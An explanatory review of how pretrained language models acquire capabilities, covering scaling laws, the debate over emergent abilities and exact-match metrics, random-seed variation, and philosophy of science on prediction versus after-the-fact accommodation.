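# Evidence that separates predictive theories of how language models acquire capabilities from after-the-fact accounts of emergence

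## Next-token prediction, capabilities and four explanations

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and outputs a probability for each item that could come next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train the model only to predict the next item, using an enormous body of text. Yet the finished model can add numbers, translate, answer history questions and write programs. Researchers have proposed several explanations of how learning to predict text produces such abilities.

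An explanation can fit results that are already known, but it may have been developed with those results in view. Correctly predicting a new result is much harder to do by accident. Prediction also matters in practice because sudden changes are harder to prepare for. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that people would have a harder time coping if models suddenly became able to find and exploit critical software flaws at a certain size than if they had improved predictably.

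### Training on the next token

Tokens are words or pieces of words. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a model that reads "So long and thanks for" and assigns the next token a probability of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. If the text continues with "all", the penalty is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, and if it continues with "that", the penalty is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. If the model had given the true token a probability of 1, the penalty would be 0. The loss is the average of these penalties over many positions, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

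Training lowers the loss by changing the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how input turns into output. A large model has billions of them, and they start out random. After each batch of text, a procedure called gradient descent adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss on that batch. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer at every position is the token that comes next. Jurafsky and Martin observe that a model can learn a lot from this task. For example, putting high probability on the last token of "The square root of 4 is 2" requires some arithmetic, and completing a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own* requires a fact about literature. Later stages of training teach a model to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer, but the explanations discussed here concern the first stage.

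Researchers can save copies of a model's parameters during training, known as checkpoints, and test the model as it was at step 1,000 or step 50,000. They can also repeat the run with a different seed, the number that fixes its random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) did both for Pythia, a family of small open models. Ten seeds now exist at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run has 154 checkpoints, closely spaced at the start and then one every thousand steps up to step 143,000. Researchers need more than one run to tell a general fact about learning from a quirk of a particular run. With ten, they can at least check whether an ability appears at the same point each time, or appears at all.

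Most large language models are transformers, networks in which components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. At each position, a head assigns a weight to each token so far and draws mostly on the tokens with high weights. These weights are its attention pattern. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple case. The model reads a string, then reads it again with the last token missing, and has to supply that token. This requires two kinds of head, one that attends to the previous token and one that copies from the string's earlier occurrence. Before the model learns the task, these heads spread their weights almost evenly.

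### How loss falls with scale

The loss of a finished model depends with surprising regularity on how large the model is and how much text it saw. A scaling law is an equation that researchers fit to this relation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here C is model size, amount of data or compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training), L∞ is a floor below which the loss never falls, and A and α are positive constants estimated from actual runs. The loss above the floor shrinks as a fixed power of C, which is why the relation is called a power law, and it forms a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found such lines for parameters, data and compute, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponents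 are small. Their fit for parameters has no floor and an exponent of about 0.076, so doubling a model's size reduces its loss by only about 5%.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and put size and data into one equation, usually known as the Chinchilla law after the 70-billion-parameter model they built to test it. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later showed that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. They recovered most of the data from a published graph and arrived at

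$$L = 1.8172 + 482.01\,N^{-0.3478} + 2085.43\,D^{-0.3658}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that an ideal predictor would still pay, since text is partly unpredictable. The second is the cost of having a finite model, the third the cost of finite training.

Under this equation, a model with 700 million parameters trained on 14 billion tokens reaches a loss of 2.63. Ten times as much of both gives 2.17, and another tenfold increase in both, which matches Chinchilla, gives 1.97. The typical probability (the geometric mean) on the true token rises from 7% to 11% to 14%. Each model takes about a hundred times the compute of the one before, and the second increase lowers the loss by less than half as much as the first, but no particular size stands out on the curve.

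The best-known practical rule from the Chinchilla work, about 20 training tokens per parameter, has held up well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that it still held even though different ways of counting the models' parameters differed by up to 15.2%. Fitted loss curves are less reliable when extrapolated far beyond the data. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, constructed an artificial set of runs for which two curves fit almost equally well, both within 1% of the best possible fit. At 300 times the largest training compute, those curves differed by a factor of about 75 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. It is therefore fair to call average loss predictable, but a close fit to small runs does not by itself determine how very large ones will perform.

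### The puzzle

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, but most people care more about capabilities, meaning tasks a model can do to a stated standard on a stated test. Researchers call such tests downstream tasks when they measure something other than next-token loss. Many downstream scores rise gradually as loss falls, but Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of exceptions in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and said that performance typically stays close to random guessing up to some critical scale and is well above random afterwards.

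Arithmetic was one of their examples. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored near zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. Their scores then jumped at about 2·10²² operations, which corresponds to 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters. The location of a jump is partly a matter of judgement. Google's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2022), a summary of the same work, describes GPT-3's curve for multi-digit addition as flat from 100 million to 13 billion parameters, with the big rise only after that. Both readings fit the scores for three-digit addition alone, which were 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

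These models are old and the sums are no longer a challenge, but the definition is still in use. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) calls it the most used in the current literature. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats it, while noting the objection that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look like a sudden leap. Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes, but abrupt gains can also appear while a single model is training, and the two are easy to confuse. Baherwani and colleagues followed single models through training and saw the probability of the correct token stay very small for a long time, then rise sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

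### Three claims under one word

Wei and colleagues treat suddenness and unpredictability as part of emergence, but their one-sentence definition mentions neither, as CSET notes. Other writers use "emergence" to mean something else. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) sorts through these uses from the standpoint of complexity science. The term covers at least three separate claims.

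One is about whether scores rise abruptly, which anyone can check by plotting the scores of enough models or checkpoints on an agreed test.

Calling an ability unpredictable means that people with certain data and a certain method could not have seen it coming. Wei and colleagues inferred from an ability's absence in small models that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from those models. That seems right for a forecaster who extends a flat line of near-zero scores, but someone who tracks a different quantity might do better. A change can be abrupt and still predictable, as when water boils. Wei and colleagues do report a good example of real surprise, though. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, when it saw only one worked example. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective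 might be to blame. Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without the architectural change they had proposed.

The remaining claim is that training produces internal structure that nobody designed or asked for. Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word "emergence" for this, and only when the structure allows a simpler description of how the system works, much as pressure and total mass let an engineer ignore individual molecules. Their definition doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. One of their candidate cases is a transformer that learned the board game Othello from move sequences alone and appeared to form an internal representation of the board, without any increase in scale. They also deny that a computer program's improvement is emergent just because it is abrupt, as when someone adds the last loop the program needs to run.

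Some authors use the word even more loosely, for any ability that developers did not explicitly train. By that definition, almost everything a pretrained model can do is emergent, so the word no longer distinguishes some abilities from others. It is more useful to define emergence narrowly, as a capability's abrupt appearance during training or as models grow. Whether anyone could have forecast that appearance is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

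### Four explanations

The compression explanation treats the model as a whole and links its test scores to a single quantity, how well it compresses text. Next-token probabilities can be used to store text in less space by giving likely tokens short codes and unlikely tokens long ones. The average code length per token is then almost exactly the loss (a loss of 1.97 nats is about 2.8 bits). Text has regularities because grammar, facts and the rules of addition lie behind it, so a model that keeps shortening the code should eventually have to capture those as well. In the simplest version of this explanation, two models that compress the same text equally well should be about equally capable, whatever their sizes and training histories.

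According to the world-model explanation, a model predicts text well because its internal states represent the situation the text describes, such as the positions of the pieces in a game when the text is a list of moves. Researchers look for these states with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given property from the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). If the explanation is right, a probe should find the relevant property. Overwriting that property inside the model should also change its next prediction to fit the altered situation, even if that situation was absent from the training data.

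Another explanation is that a model gains an ability when the circuit for it has formed. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The textbook example involves induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. A partly formed circuit may help the model very little. Baherwani and colleagues defend a version of this explanation for Pythia, linking abilities such as pattern completion to the learning of particular attention patterns. If the explanation is right, the components should form when the ability appears, disabling them should remove the ability, and supplying them early should make it appear sooner.

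The last explanation, proposed by Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, is that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta, each of which the network has either learned or not. It learns the most frequently useful quanta first. Each is learned suddenly, but the total loss looks smooth because there are so many quanta and most make only a small difference to the average. This would explain how abilities can appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly. The theory also makes a measurable prediction that how often the quanta are used in the training text should follow a power law, with an exponent that matches the one in the scaling law.

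More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A circuit may implement a world model, and acquiring one of Michaud's quanta may mean forming a circuit. Either event can lower the loss, which is all that compression measures. Evidence for one explanation is therefore often not evidence against the others. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs a case where they imply different results. One such case is a pair of models with the same loss on the same text, where one model lacks a circuit that some task requires. The simple compression account implies that both models will score equally on that task, while the circuit account implies that the model without the circuit will score lower.

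## What separates a prediction from an explanation made afterwards

Suppose an experimenter finds such a pair of models, and the one without the circuit scores lower. Most people would be more impressed if supporters of the circuit account had predicted that result than if they had developed the account after seeing the scores. Philosophers of science call fitting a theory to known results "accommodation". They have argued since the 1840s about whether a successful prediction supports a theory more than an accommodation does.

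### Does it matter which came first?

William Whewell thought that predicting a result supports a theory more than explaining it afterwards does. He argued that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance and so must be true. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later gave a more careful version of this reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes at length. Keynes held that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that the extra support comes entirely from this reason. On his view, a mere guess gains no extra support from being made before the data that confirm it.

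Colin Howson showed that facts used to build a hypothesis can still support it, contrary to Ronald Giere's argument that they cannot because they never had a chance to refute it. If someone draws a few thousand tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and 30% are black, the draws strongly support the hypothesis that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black, even though that hypothesis comes straight from the draws.

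A thought experiment by Patrick Maher gives a strong reason to value prediction. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down 100 results before the coin is tossed, gets the first 99 right and also has heads for the last. Both make the same claim about the last toss and have the same evidence, but most people would rather bet with the person who wrote the list in advance. The probability of guessing 99 tosses correctly by chance is about 1.6·10⁻³⁰, so that person almost certainly has a method that works. Marc Lange pointed out that if the tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, we would be nearly as confident in the first person's prediction as in the second's, because everyone can see the pattern. This suggests a more modest view, weak predictivism, which holds that a successful prediction is a sign of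 some other virtue and matters less when people can check for that virtue directly.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, propose that the virtue in question is the avoidance of overfitting. Real measurements contain noise. A curve with enough adjustable constants can pass through every point, noise included, and then go badly wrong on the next one. In their example, Penny Predictor builds a theory on part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator has all the data before she starts. If nobody can see how they worked, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and there is no such evidence about Annie. If the theories are open to inspection, there are direct checks, such as the Akaike information criterion. It scores a model by

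$$\log \Pr(\text{data} \mid \text{best-fitting version of the model}) - k$$

where k is the number of adjustable constants. An extra constant has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 1 to be worth including. Once both theories have their scores, Hitchcock and Sober see no further reason to care who predicted what.

This middle position suits research on language models because outsiders often cannot see how a researcher arrived at a result. A paper may report one equation with five constants and leave out the other equations, accuracy measures and checkpoints that its authors tried first. The Akaike score does not penalize those discarded attempts, but they do not help predict data that nobody has collected yet.

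A theory can avoid overfitting and still give the wrong explanation. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, note that Hitchcock and Sober's argument covers only the step from scattered data to the pattern behind them. John Worrall's work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, concerns the further step from that pattern to a theory. Physicists can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the bright and dark fringes it makes after passing through two slits. The fringes then support the claim that sodium light is a wave of that length, but only for someone who already has independent reason to think that light is a wave. Similarly, the training runs used to fix a scaling law's exponent are good evidence for its value if loss does follow a power law, but little evidence for any account of why it does.

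Philosophers now usually say that a theory predicted a result if the theorist did not use that result in building it, however old the result is. Someone with a new theory can therefore test it on checkpoints that other people released years ago. But outsiders cannot easily tell what the theorist used, and the theorist may have tailored the theory to a half-remembered graph without noticing. Douglas and Magnus observe that dates are easier to check. They also imagine a scientist who secretly runs an experiment, adjusts her theory to the outcome and then announces that outcome as a prediction. If only the fit between theory and data mattered, her lie would be scientifically unimportant. Dellsén (2025), however, argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that data a theory was built to fit may be more trustworthy than data it predicted, because someone who has already announced a prediction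 has a motive to manipulate the data.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues in *Severe Testing* (2025) that data warrant a hypothesis only if the hypothesis agrees with them and would very probably have done worse on the test if it were false. *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts* (Mayo, 2008) contrasts the eclipse observations of 1919 with astrology. Einstein's theory predicted that the sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, and a close match would have been extraordinary if the theory were wrong about the bending. A vague horoscope, by contrast, would fit almost any week whether or not astrology were true.

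In simple cases, severity can be calculated. Suppose a measurement is two standard deviations above some assumed value. If that value were correct, a result this high would occur about 3% of the time, so the claim that the true value is higher passes with a severity of 0.97. That figure holds only if the researcher made a single comparison. Someone who searches 20 unrelated measurements of a model's internals for one that changes when an ability appears has a 46% chance of finding at least one false match at that standard (1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46). Reporting the match without the other 19 measurements would badly overstate the evidence.

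Fitting a claim to known data is harmless when the procedure is very unlikely to give a wrong answer. A teacher who calculates a class's average test score is fitting a claim to the data, but the claim could not fit the data if it were false. Some advance predictions are weak tests of an explanation. Supporters of the compression, world-model, circuit and quanta explanations would all predict that the next, larger model will have a lower loss, and so would someone who had no explanation and simply extended the scaling law.

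### Which claims about scaling can fail?

A test of a claim can be severe only if some result would count against the claim. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, apply this requirement to two versions of the idea that scale brings ability. The weak version holds that loss falls as a power law in training compute. It would be false if, for example, loss stopped falling as compute grew. The strong version holds that new cognitive abilities emerge abruptly and unpredictably as loss falls. It names no ability and no scale, so if a larger model shows nothing new, a defender can always say that the next one will. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin conclude that the weak version is falsifiable but uninteresting by itself, because people care about loss mainly for its supposed link to ability. They consider the strong version interesting but unfalsifiable.

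They treat the weak version as a little easier to refute than it is. The Chinchilla equation has a floor, so loss should level off eventually, and a researcher who is free to re-estimate the floor after every new run can make the equation fit a good deal of flattening. The claim is easy to refute only once somebody has fixed its constants.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin are right about the strong version, but their argument applies less widely than it may seem to. For example, a theory might predict that a model trained on a certain dataset will pass 50% on a certain arithmetic test somewhere between 10 and 30 billion parameters. A 30-billion-parameter model that scores 5% would refute it. A theory that names the ability and the scale is therefore falsifiable, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask for such theories. They want researchers to name exact abilities before scaling up and to preregister their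 hypotheses and analyses, which means putting them on record before running the experiment. Some claims of unpredictability can also be refuted, such as the claim that nobody can forecast a particular ability from models below 1 billion parameters, which is false as soon as somebody does it reliably.

Their worry about measurement is harder to answer. Intelligence tests are informative about people partly because people's scores on different tests correlate, a sign that the tests measure something in common. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin regard the IQs that commentators had assigned to GPT-4 (150) and Claude 3 (100) as effectively meaningless, because nobody had shown that the tests measure the same thing in a language model. A forecaster can avoid this problem by predicting a score on a particular test without claiming anything about a general faculty such as reasoning. Success then shows only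 that she can predict that score, which may not matter outside the test.

### A ladder of evidence

Studies of how capabilities arise differ greatly in how easily their claims could have been proved wrong. The invented cases below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, and all concern the ability to close nested brackets in computer code. A model counts as having this ability if it answers at least 90% of a 500-item test correctly.

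1. Retelling known data. A researcher looks at a finished run, sees the score jump at step 40,000, when the loss was 2.4, and concludes that the ability requires a loss of 2.4. If the jump had come at step 60,000, she would have named the loss at that step instead. No outcome of this run could have proved her wrong.

2. Fitting held-out data. She fits a curve of score against loss to 30 models, then checks it on ten others that she had set aside, and is off by 3 percentage points on average. This guards against overfitting, provided that she does not keep changing the curve until it suits the ten. But all 40 models are of similar sizes, so she has learned little about larger ones.

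3. Extrapolating. Using models of up to 1 billion parameters, she states that a model of 10 billion will score between 70% and 80%. Curves that agree on small models can diverge widely on large ones, so a correct answer is worth more here. It still leaves the cause open, since several explanations may imply the same rising curve.

4. Predicting the effect of an intervention. She believes that one attention head keeps track of how many brackets are open. She predicts that disabling it will cut a model's score from 92% to below 20%, that disabling any of 20 other heads will cost less than 5 points, and that the loss on ordinary prose will hardly change. A head that merely happened to develop at the same time as the ability would fail this test.

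5. Registering a forecast. Before starting 12 new runs, she publishes a rule. Once a certain measurement of the head passes 0.3, the model will acquire the ability 5,000 to 15,000 steps later, and if the measurement never passes 0.3, the model will never acquire it. She also publishes the test, the scoring and a baseline to beat, which always guesses the average date from earlier runs. In four of the runs she removes nearly all nested brackets from the training text, expecting the ability never to appear. If the alarm goes off in three of these negative runs, it is a poor alarm even if it also went off in time in the other eight.

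Extrapolation tests how far a pattern holds, while intervention tests whether one thing depends on another, so neither can replace the other. A registered forecast may also succeed for the wrong reason. For example, a measurement can rise before an ability appears without helping to cause it. Such a measurement can still serve as a warning, but it doesn't explain why the ability appeared.

Researchers have tried registering forecasts of induction, but Rubin (2025) argues that registration does not make the severity of a test easier to judge if researchers may depart from their plan after seeing the data. Nobody knows how often they would have departed from it if the data had been different, so nobody knows how many false positives the procedure allows. If the bracket researcher lowers her standard from 90% to 85% because one run stalled at 87%, readers should count that run as a miss.

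### How much a correct forecast is worth

The law of likelihood, a rule from the philosopher Ian Hacking, compares how well data support two hypotheses. As *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2019) states it, data are better evidence for the hypothesis under which they are more probable. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how much better.

Divide a training run of 100,000 steps into ten equal windows, and suppose everyone agrees that the ability will appear in one of them. A forecaster names steps 30,000 to 40,000. A rival has no idea and gives every window a probability of 0.1. The ability appears at step 36,000, so

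$$\frac{\Pr(\text{observed window} \mid \text{forecast})}{\Pr(\text{observed window} \mid \text{even spread})} = \frac{1}{0.1} = 10$$

and the forecast gains tenfold support over its rival. Someone who had thought the rival four times as likely to be right should now favour the forecast by 10 to 4. Had the ability appeared in any other window, the ratio would have been zero. A more cautious forecaster might put 0.8 on her window and spread the remaining 0.2 over the other nine. She gains a factor of 8 if she is right and loses a factor of 4.5 if she is wrong.

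The story that the ability appears "when the model has understood nesting" is compatible with all ten windows. If it makes them equally likely, each gets a probability of 0.1, the ratio is 0.1/0.1 = 1, and the date adds no support for the story.

The storyteller may reply that her story implied steps 30,000 to 40,000 all along. That version gives the observed window a probability of 1, so its likelihood ratio is 10, the same as for the real forecast. This is one of Mayo's main objections to relying on likelihood ratios, because they are the same whether someone fixed the hypothesis beforehand or constructed it to fit. One remedy is to count the other versions of the story she could have told. There are ten in all, one for each window, and each starts with a tenth of the story's initial probability. The observation makes the matching version ten times as probable and rules out the other nine,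 so the story as a whole is exactly as credible as before. The same problem arises when ten forecasters each name a different window. One of them is bound to be right, and anyone who hears only from that forecaster will overrate her method.

The factor of 10 also depends on having a weak rival. Mayo discusses the case of a single white swan, which refutes "all swans are black" and so gives "90% of swans are white" an infinite advantage over it, but does almost nothing to rule out 30% or 60%. In the bracket example, if six of ten earlier runs acquired the ability in the window the forecaster named, a rival who copies that record gives the window 0.6, and the forecaster's gain shrinks to about 1.7. If half of all earlier runs never acquired the ability, a rival with no view about timing would give 0.5 to "never" and 0.05 to each window, and the same hit would give the forecaster a factor of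 20. A reader can't tell which of these figures applies without a baseline and some negative runs.

If each correct prediction favors a theory by a factor of 10, correct predictions about three unrelated abilities would together favor it by a factor of 1,000. Correct predictions about three seeds of one model are much weaker evidence if the seeds all tend to learn the ability at about the same step.

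### Is a predictive theory forming?

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory with falsifiable quantitative predictions is already taking shape. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics, and want it to derive the average behaviour of networks during training from first principles. They point to five bodies of work: simplified networks whose training can be solved exactly, the limits networks approach as their size goes to infinity, simple empirical laws such as scaling laws, theories of the training settings developers choose, and regularities that recur across very different networks.

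The clearest predictive success of infinite-width theory concerns the learning rate, which controls how far gradient descent moves the parameters at each step. The best learning rate normally changes as a network gets wider, and searching for it again on a very large model is expensive. Theorists used the mathematics of infinitely wide networks to work out how to rescale the settings so that the best rate stays nearly constant. Developers can then find it on a small model and use it on a large one. This extrapolation could plainly have failed, though Simon and colleagues admit that the theory does not fully explain why it works so well at realistic widths. They also say that a general benefit of finite size that nothing else could provide would refute their broader assumption that real networks approximate infinite ones.

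Other successful theories began as explanations made after the fact. Experimenters noticed that when gradient descent uses the whole dataset at every step, the steepest curvature of the loss rises to about 2 divided by the learning rate and then stays there. Theorists later explained this, and further work predicted the path of the parameters, which new measurements closely matched.

The reviewer in *Quick Paper Review*, a sceptical response, argues that apart from the rules for learning rates and similar settings, the field has mostly derived phenomena that experimenters had already found. The reviewer adds that even those rules can come from trial and error or from toy models, and reports hearing from engineers that the academic theory had not helped them with large language models. A commenter suggests that if good theories of the learning process connect so poorly with the largest models,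 the missing part is probably a theory of the data. The reviewer wonders why a theory of data would be any more useful. Simon and colleagues think both kinds of theory are necessary.

Simon and colleagues concede that nobody can yet reliably calculate the exponent of a scaling law from the dataset and the architecture, although recent work has made a start. They call this calculation a decisive test for any theory of scaling laws, and list Michaud's quanta theory among the candidates. Predicting capabilities is even further off. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of circuits to biology and the study of a model's abilities to psychology, with physics and psychology at opposite ends. Learning mechanics could meet all its own standards without predicting the training step at which a model will learn to close brackets.

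## Sudden jumps produced by the metric or the random seed

A theory of why abilities appear suddenly is necessary only if they do appear suddenly. Some researchers think many published jumps come from how answers are scored. Others point out that most scaling plots show only one training run per model size, and that a second run might have given a different curve.

### How exact-match scoring bends a smooth curve

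Arithmetic tests usually count an answer as right only if every token in it is right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, worked out what this rule does to the scores of models that improve steadily with size. They assume that the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N. The probability of getting one token right is then e to the power of minus the loss. If errors on different tokens are independent, the probability of getting all T tokens right is

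$$\text{exact match}(N) \approx \left[e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}\right]^{T}$$

where c is a positive constant and α a negative one. The part in brackets is the per-token accuracy, which rises gradually towards 1 as models grow. Raising it to the power T keeps the score near zero until the per-token accuracy is quite high. For an answer of ten tokens, the numbers are:

| Per-token accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers entirely right |
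|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

For ten-token answers, raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three errors from the average answer but adds only 11 percentage points to the score, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 removes half an error and adds 25 points. The supposed threshold also rises with answer length. To get half of all answers right, a model needs a per-token accuracy of 0.5 for one-token answers, 0.87 for five tokens and 0.93 for ten.

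Small test sets can hide early progress. If an answer counts only when all ten of its tokens are correct, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 has a 91% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. On 10,000 questions, it would get about ten right.

The formula assumes that token errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false. With a per-token accuracy of 0.9, the exact-match rate could be anywhere from 0%, if every answer contains an error, to 90%, if all the errors fall in a tenth of the answers. The formula's assumption about how errors are spread therefore has to be checked against real models.

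### What changing the metric did

Schaeffer and colleagues drew three predictions from their account. The jump should disappear if one scores the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. Small models should have low but nonzero accuracy on a large enough test. Accuracy should fall roughly geometrically as answers get longer.

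"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested its three predictions on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, and all three held. Exact-match scores jumped for answers of four or five digits, while edit distance on the same outputs improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

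The models were old, and the BIG-Bench paper, which introduced a collection of more than 200 language-model tasks, had already reported that partial credit smooths out some jumps. Still, the predictions could have failed, since the smallest models might have done no better than chance however many questions they answered. The evidence is weaker at the largest sizes because the top two models differ in size by a factor of 26, and four points can look smooth even if performance jumps somewhere in a gap that wide.

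Schaeffer and colleagues also examined published BIG-Bench results and found that more than 92% of the jumps people had identified by hand occurred under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice grade, which gives 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often each rule was used, because two very popular rules would account for most of the jumps anyway. In a more direct test with Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities a model gives to the options.

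Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. In networks trained to compress and reconstruct photographs, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct them seemed to appear suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when a sequence counted as correct only if every character in it was classified correctly. These experiments show that a scoring rule is enough to create a jump, but not that scoring rules created all the published ones. The paper explicitly leaves open that language models may have genuine emergent abilities.

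### Jumps that survive

Jason Wei, who led the paper that made emergent abilities famous, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) that people often need the whole answer to be right. In his example, someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 doesn't help them. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete whose jumps get higher gradually but whose chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Success on long chains of reasoning can rise sharply too. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% raises the success rate on the task from 37% to 90%.

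This makes the jump real for the user, but nothing sudden has to happen inside the model. To predict the jump, a forecaster would need to know the steps and the model's success rate on each. Windows on Theory notes that people often can't break a complex task into predictable parts before someone has solved it. Wei accepted that a smooth substitute measure would be very valuable if it predicted the score people care about, but in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that any did.

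Critics have also challenged the smooth curves. The correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) observe that an answer of 2724 is only one token off by edit distance but wrong by 7,000. They add that when Schaeffer and colleagues enlarged the test set, they plotted accuracy on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to almost 100% look modest.

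Berti and colleagues' objection to the automatic search for jumps in BIG-Bench is less convincing. The search divides the range of results by the typical difference between neighbouring model sizes, and Schaeffer and colleagues required a value above 100. Berti and colleagues suggest that values from 20 to 100 might also count, and give the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. That looks like a jump, but its value is only 8.5, which is below even their looser threshold. The formula isn't much help with so few model sizes.

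The better counterexamples are jumps in continuous measures. Wei shows a large kink in the loss itself on a task of rewriting English in the International Phonetic Alphabet. Berti and colleagues cite a jump in French-to-English translation under BLEU, which gives partial credit for short runs of words that match a reference translation. But partial credit alone isn't enough to make a measure smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues had found in simulations that BLEU changes sharply when the error rate per token changes only slightly, so the translation jump may be another effect of scoring.

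*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested the metric explanation on two multiple-choice exam benchmarks, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. It tracked models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all improved past chance level at about the same point, which Du and colleagues describe as a threshold in pretraining loss. Performance then improved gradually, so the result is better evidence that progress starts late than that it happens all at once.

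Du and colleagues also found that the Brier score can improve smoothly without any progress on the task. On four-option questions where each option is correct equally often, a model that always answers A with full confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5, and lower is better. A model that gives every option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75, although it is no better at identifying the correct answers. Du and colleagues suspect that this happened in the LaMDA comparison, where they estimate that only the largest model did better than uninformed guessing. That estimate depends on an inference about how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the scores.

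Long answers also cannot explain the sharp rises that Baherwani and colleagues saw during training. Their tasks require a single-token answer, so exact-match scoring does not multiply the probabilities of several tokens. Their plots could still hide some progress, because a probability that rises from one in a million to one in a thousand looks flat on a linear axis. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still an open question which of the rest reflect a real change in the model's internal mechanisms.

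### One run per size

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation that could apply even to jumps in continuous measures. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with the answer written backwards and hints marking each digit's position, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained models from 200 random seeds at each model size. For a second task, counting from one number to another, they used 250 seeds per size and tested on sequences twice as long as the longest in training.

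At many model sizes, the distribution of scores across seeds had two peaks. Some seeds handled the longer problems well, others failed almost completely, and few scored in between. As the addition models grew, more seeds succeeded. The most common score jumped when successes began to outnumber failures, but the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

Using only one seed per model size can therefore produce a jump or hide one. On the counting task, seed 93 gives a sharp jump and seed 205 gives an almost straight line, with the same data and training settings. Starting weights generated from the same seed have no meaningful relation across model sizes, so each curve is a series of separate random draws.

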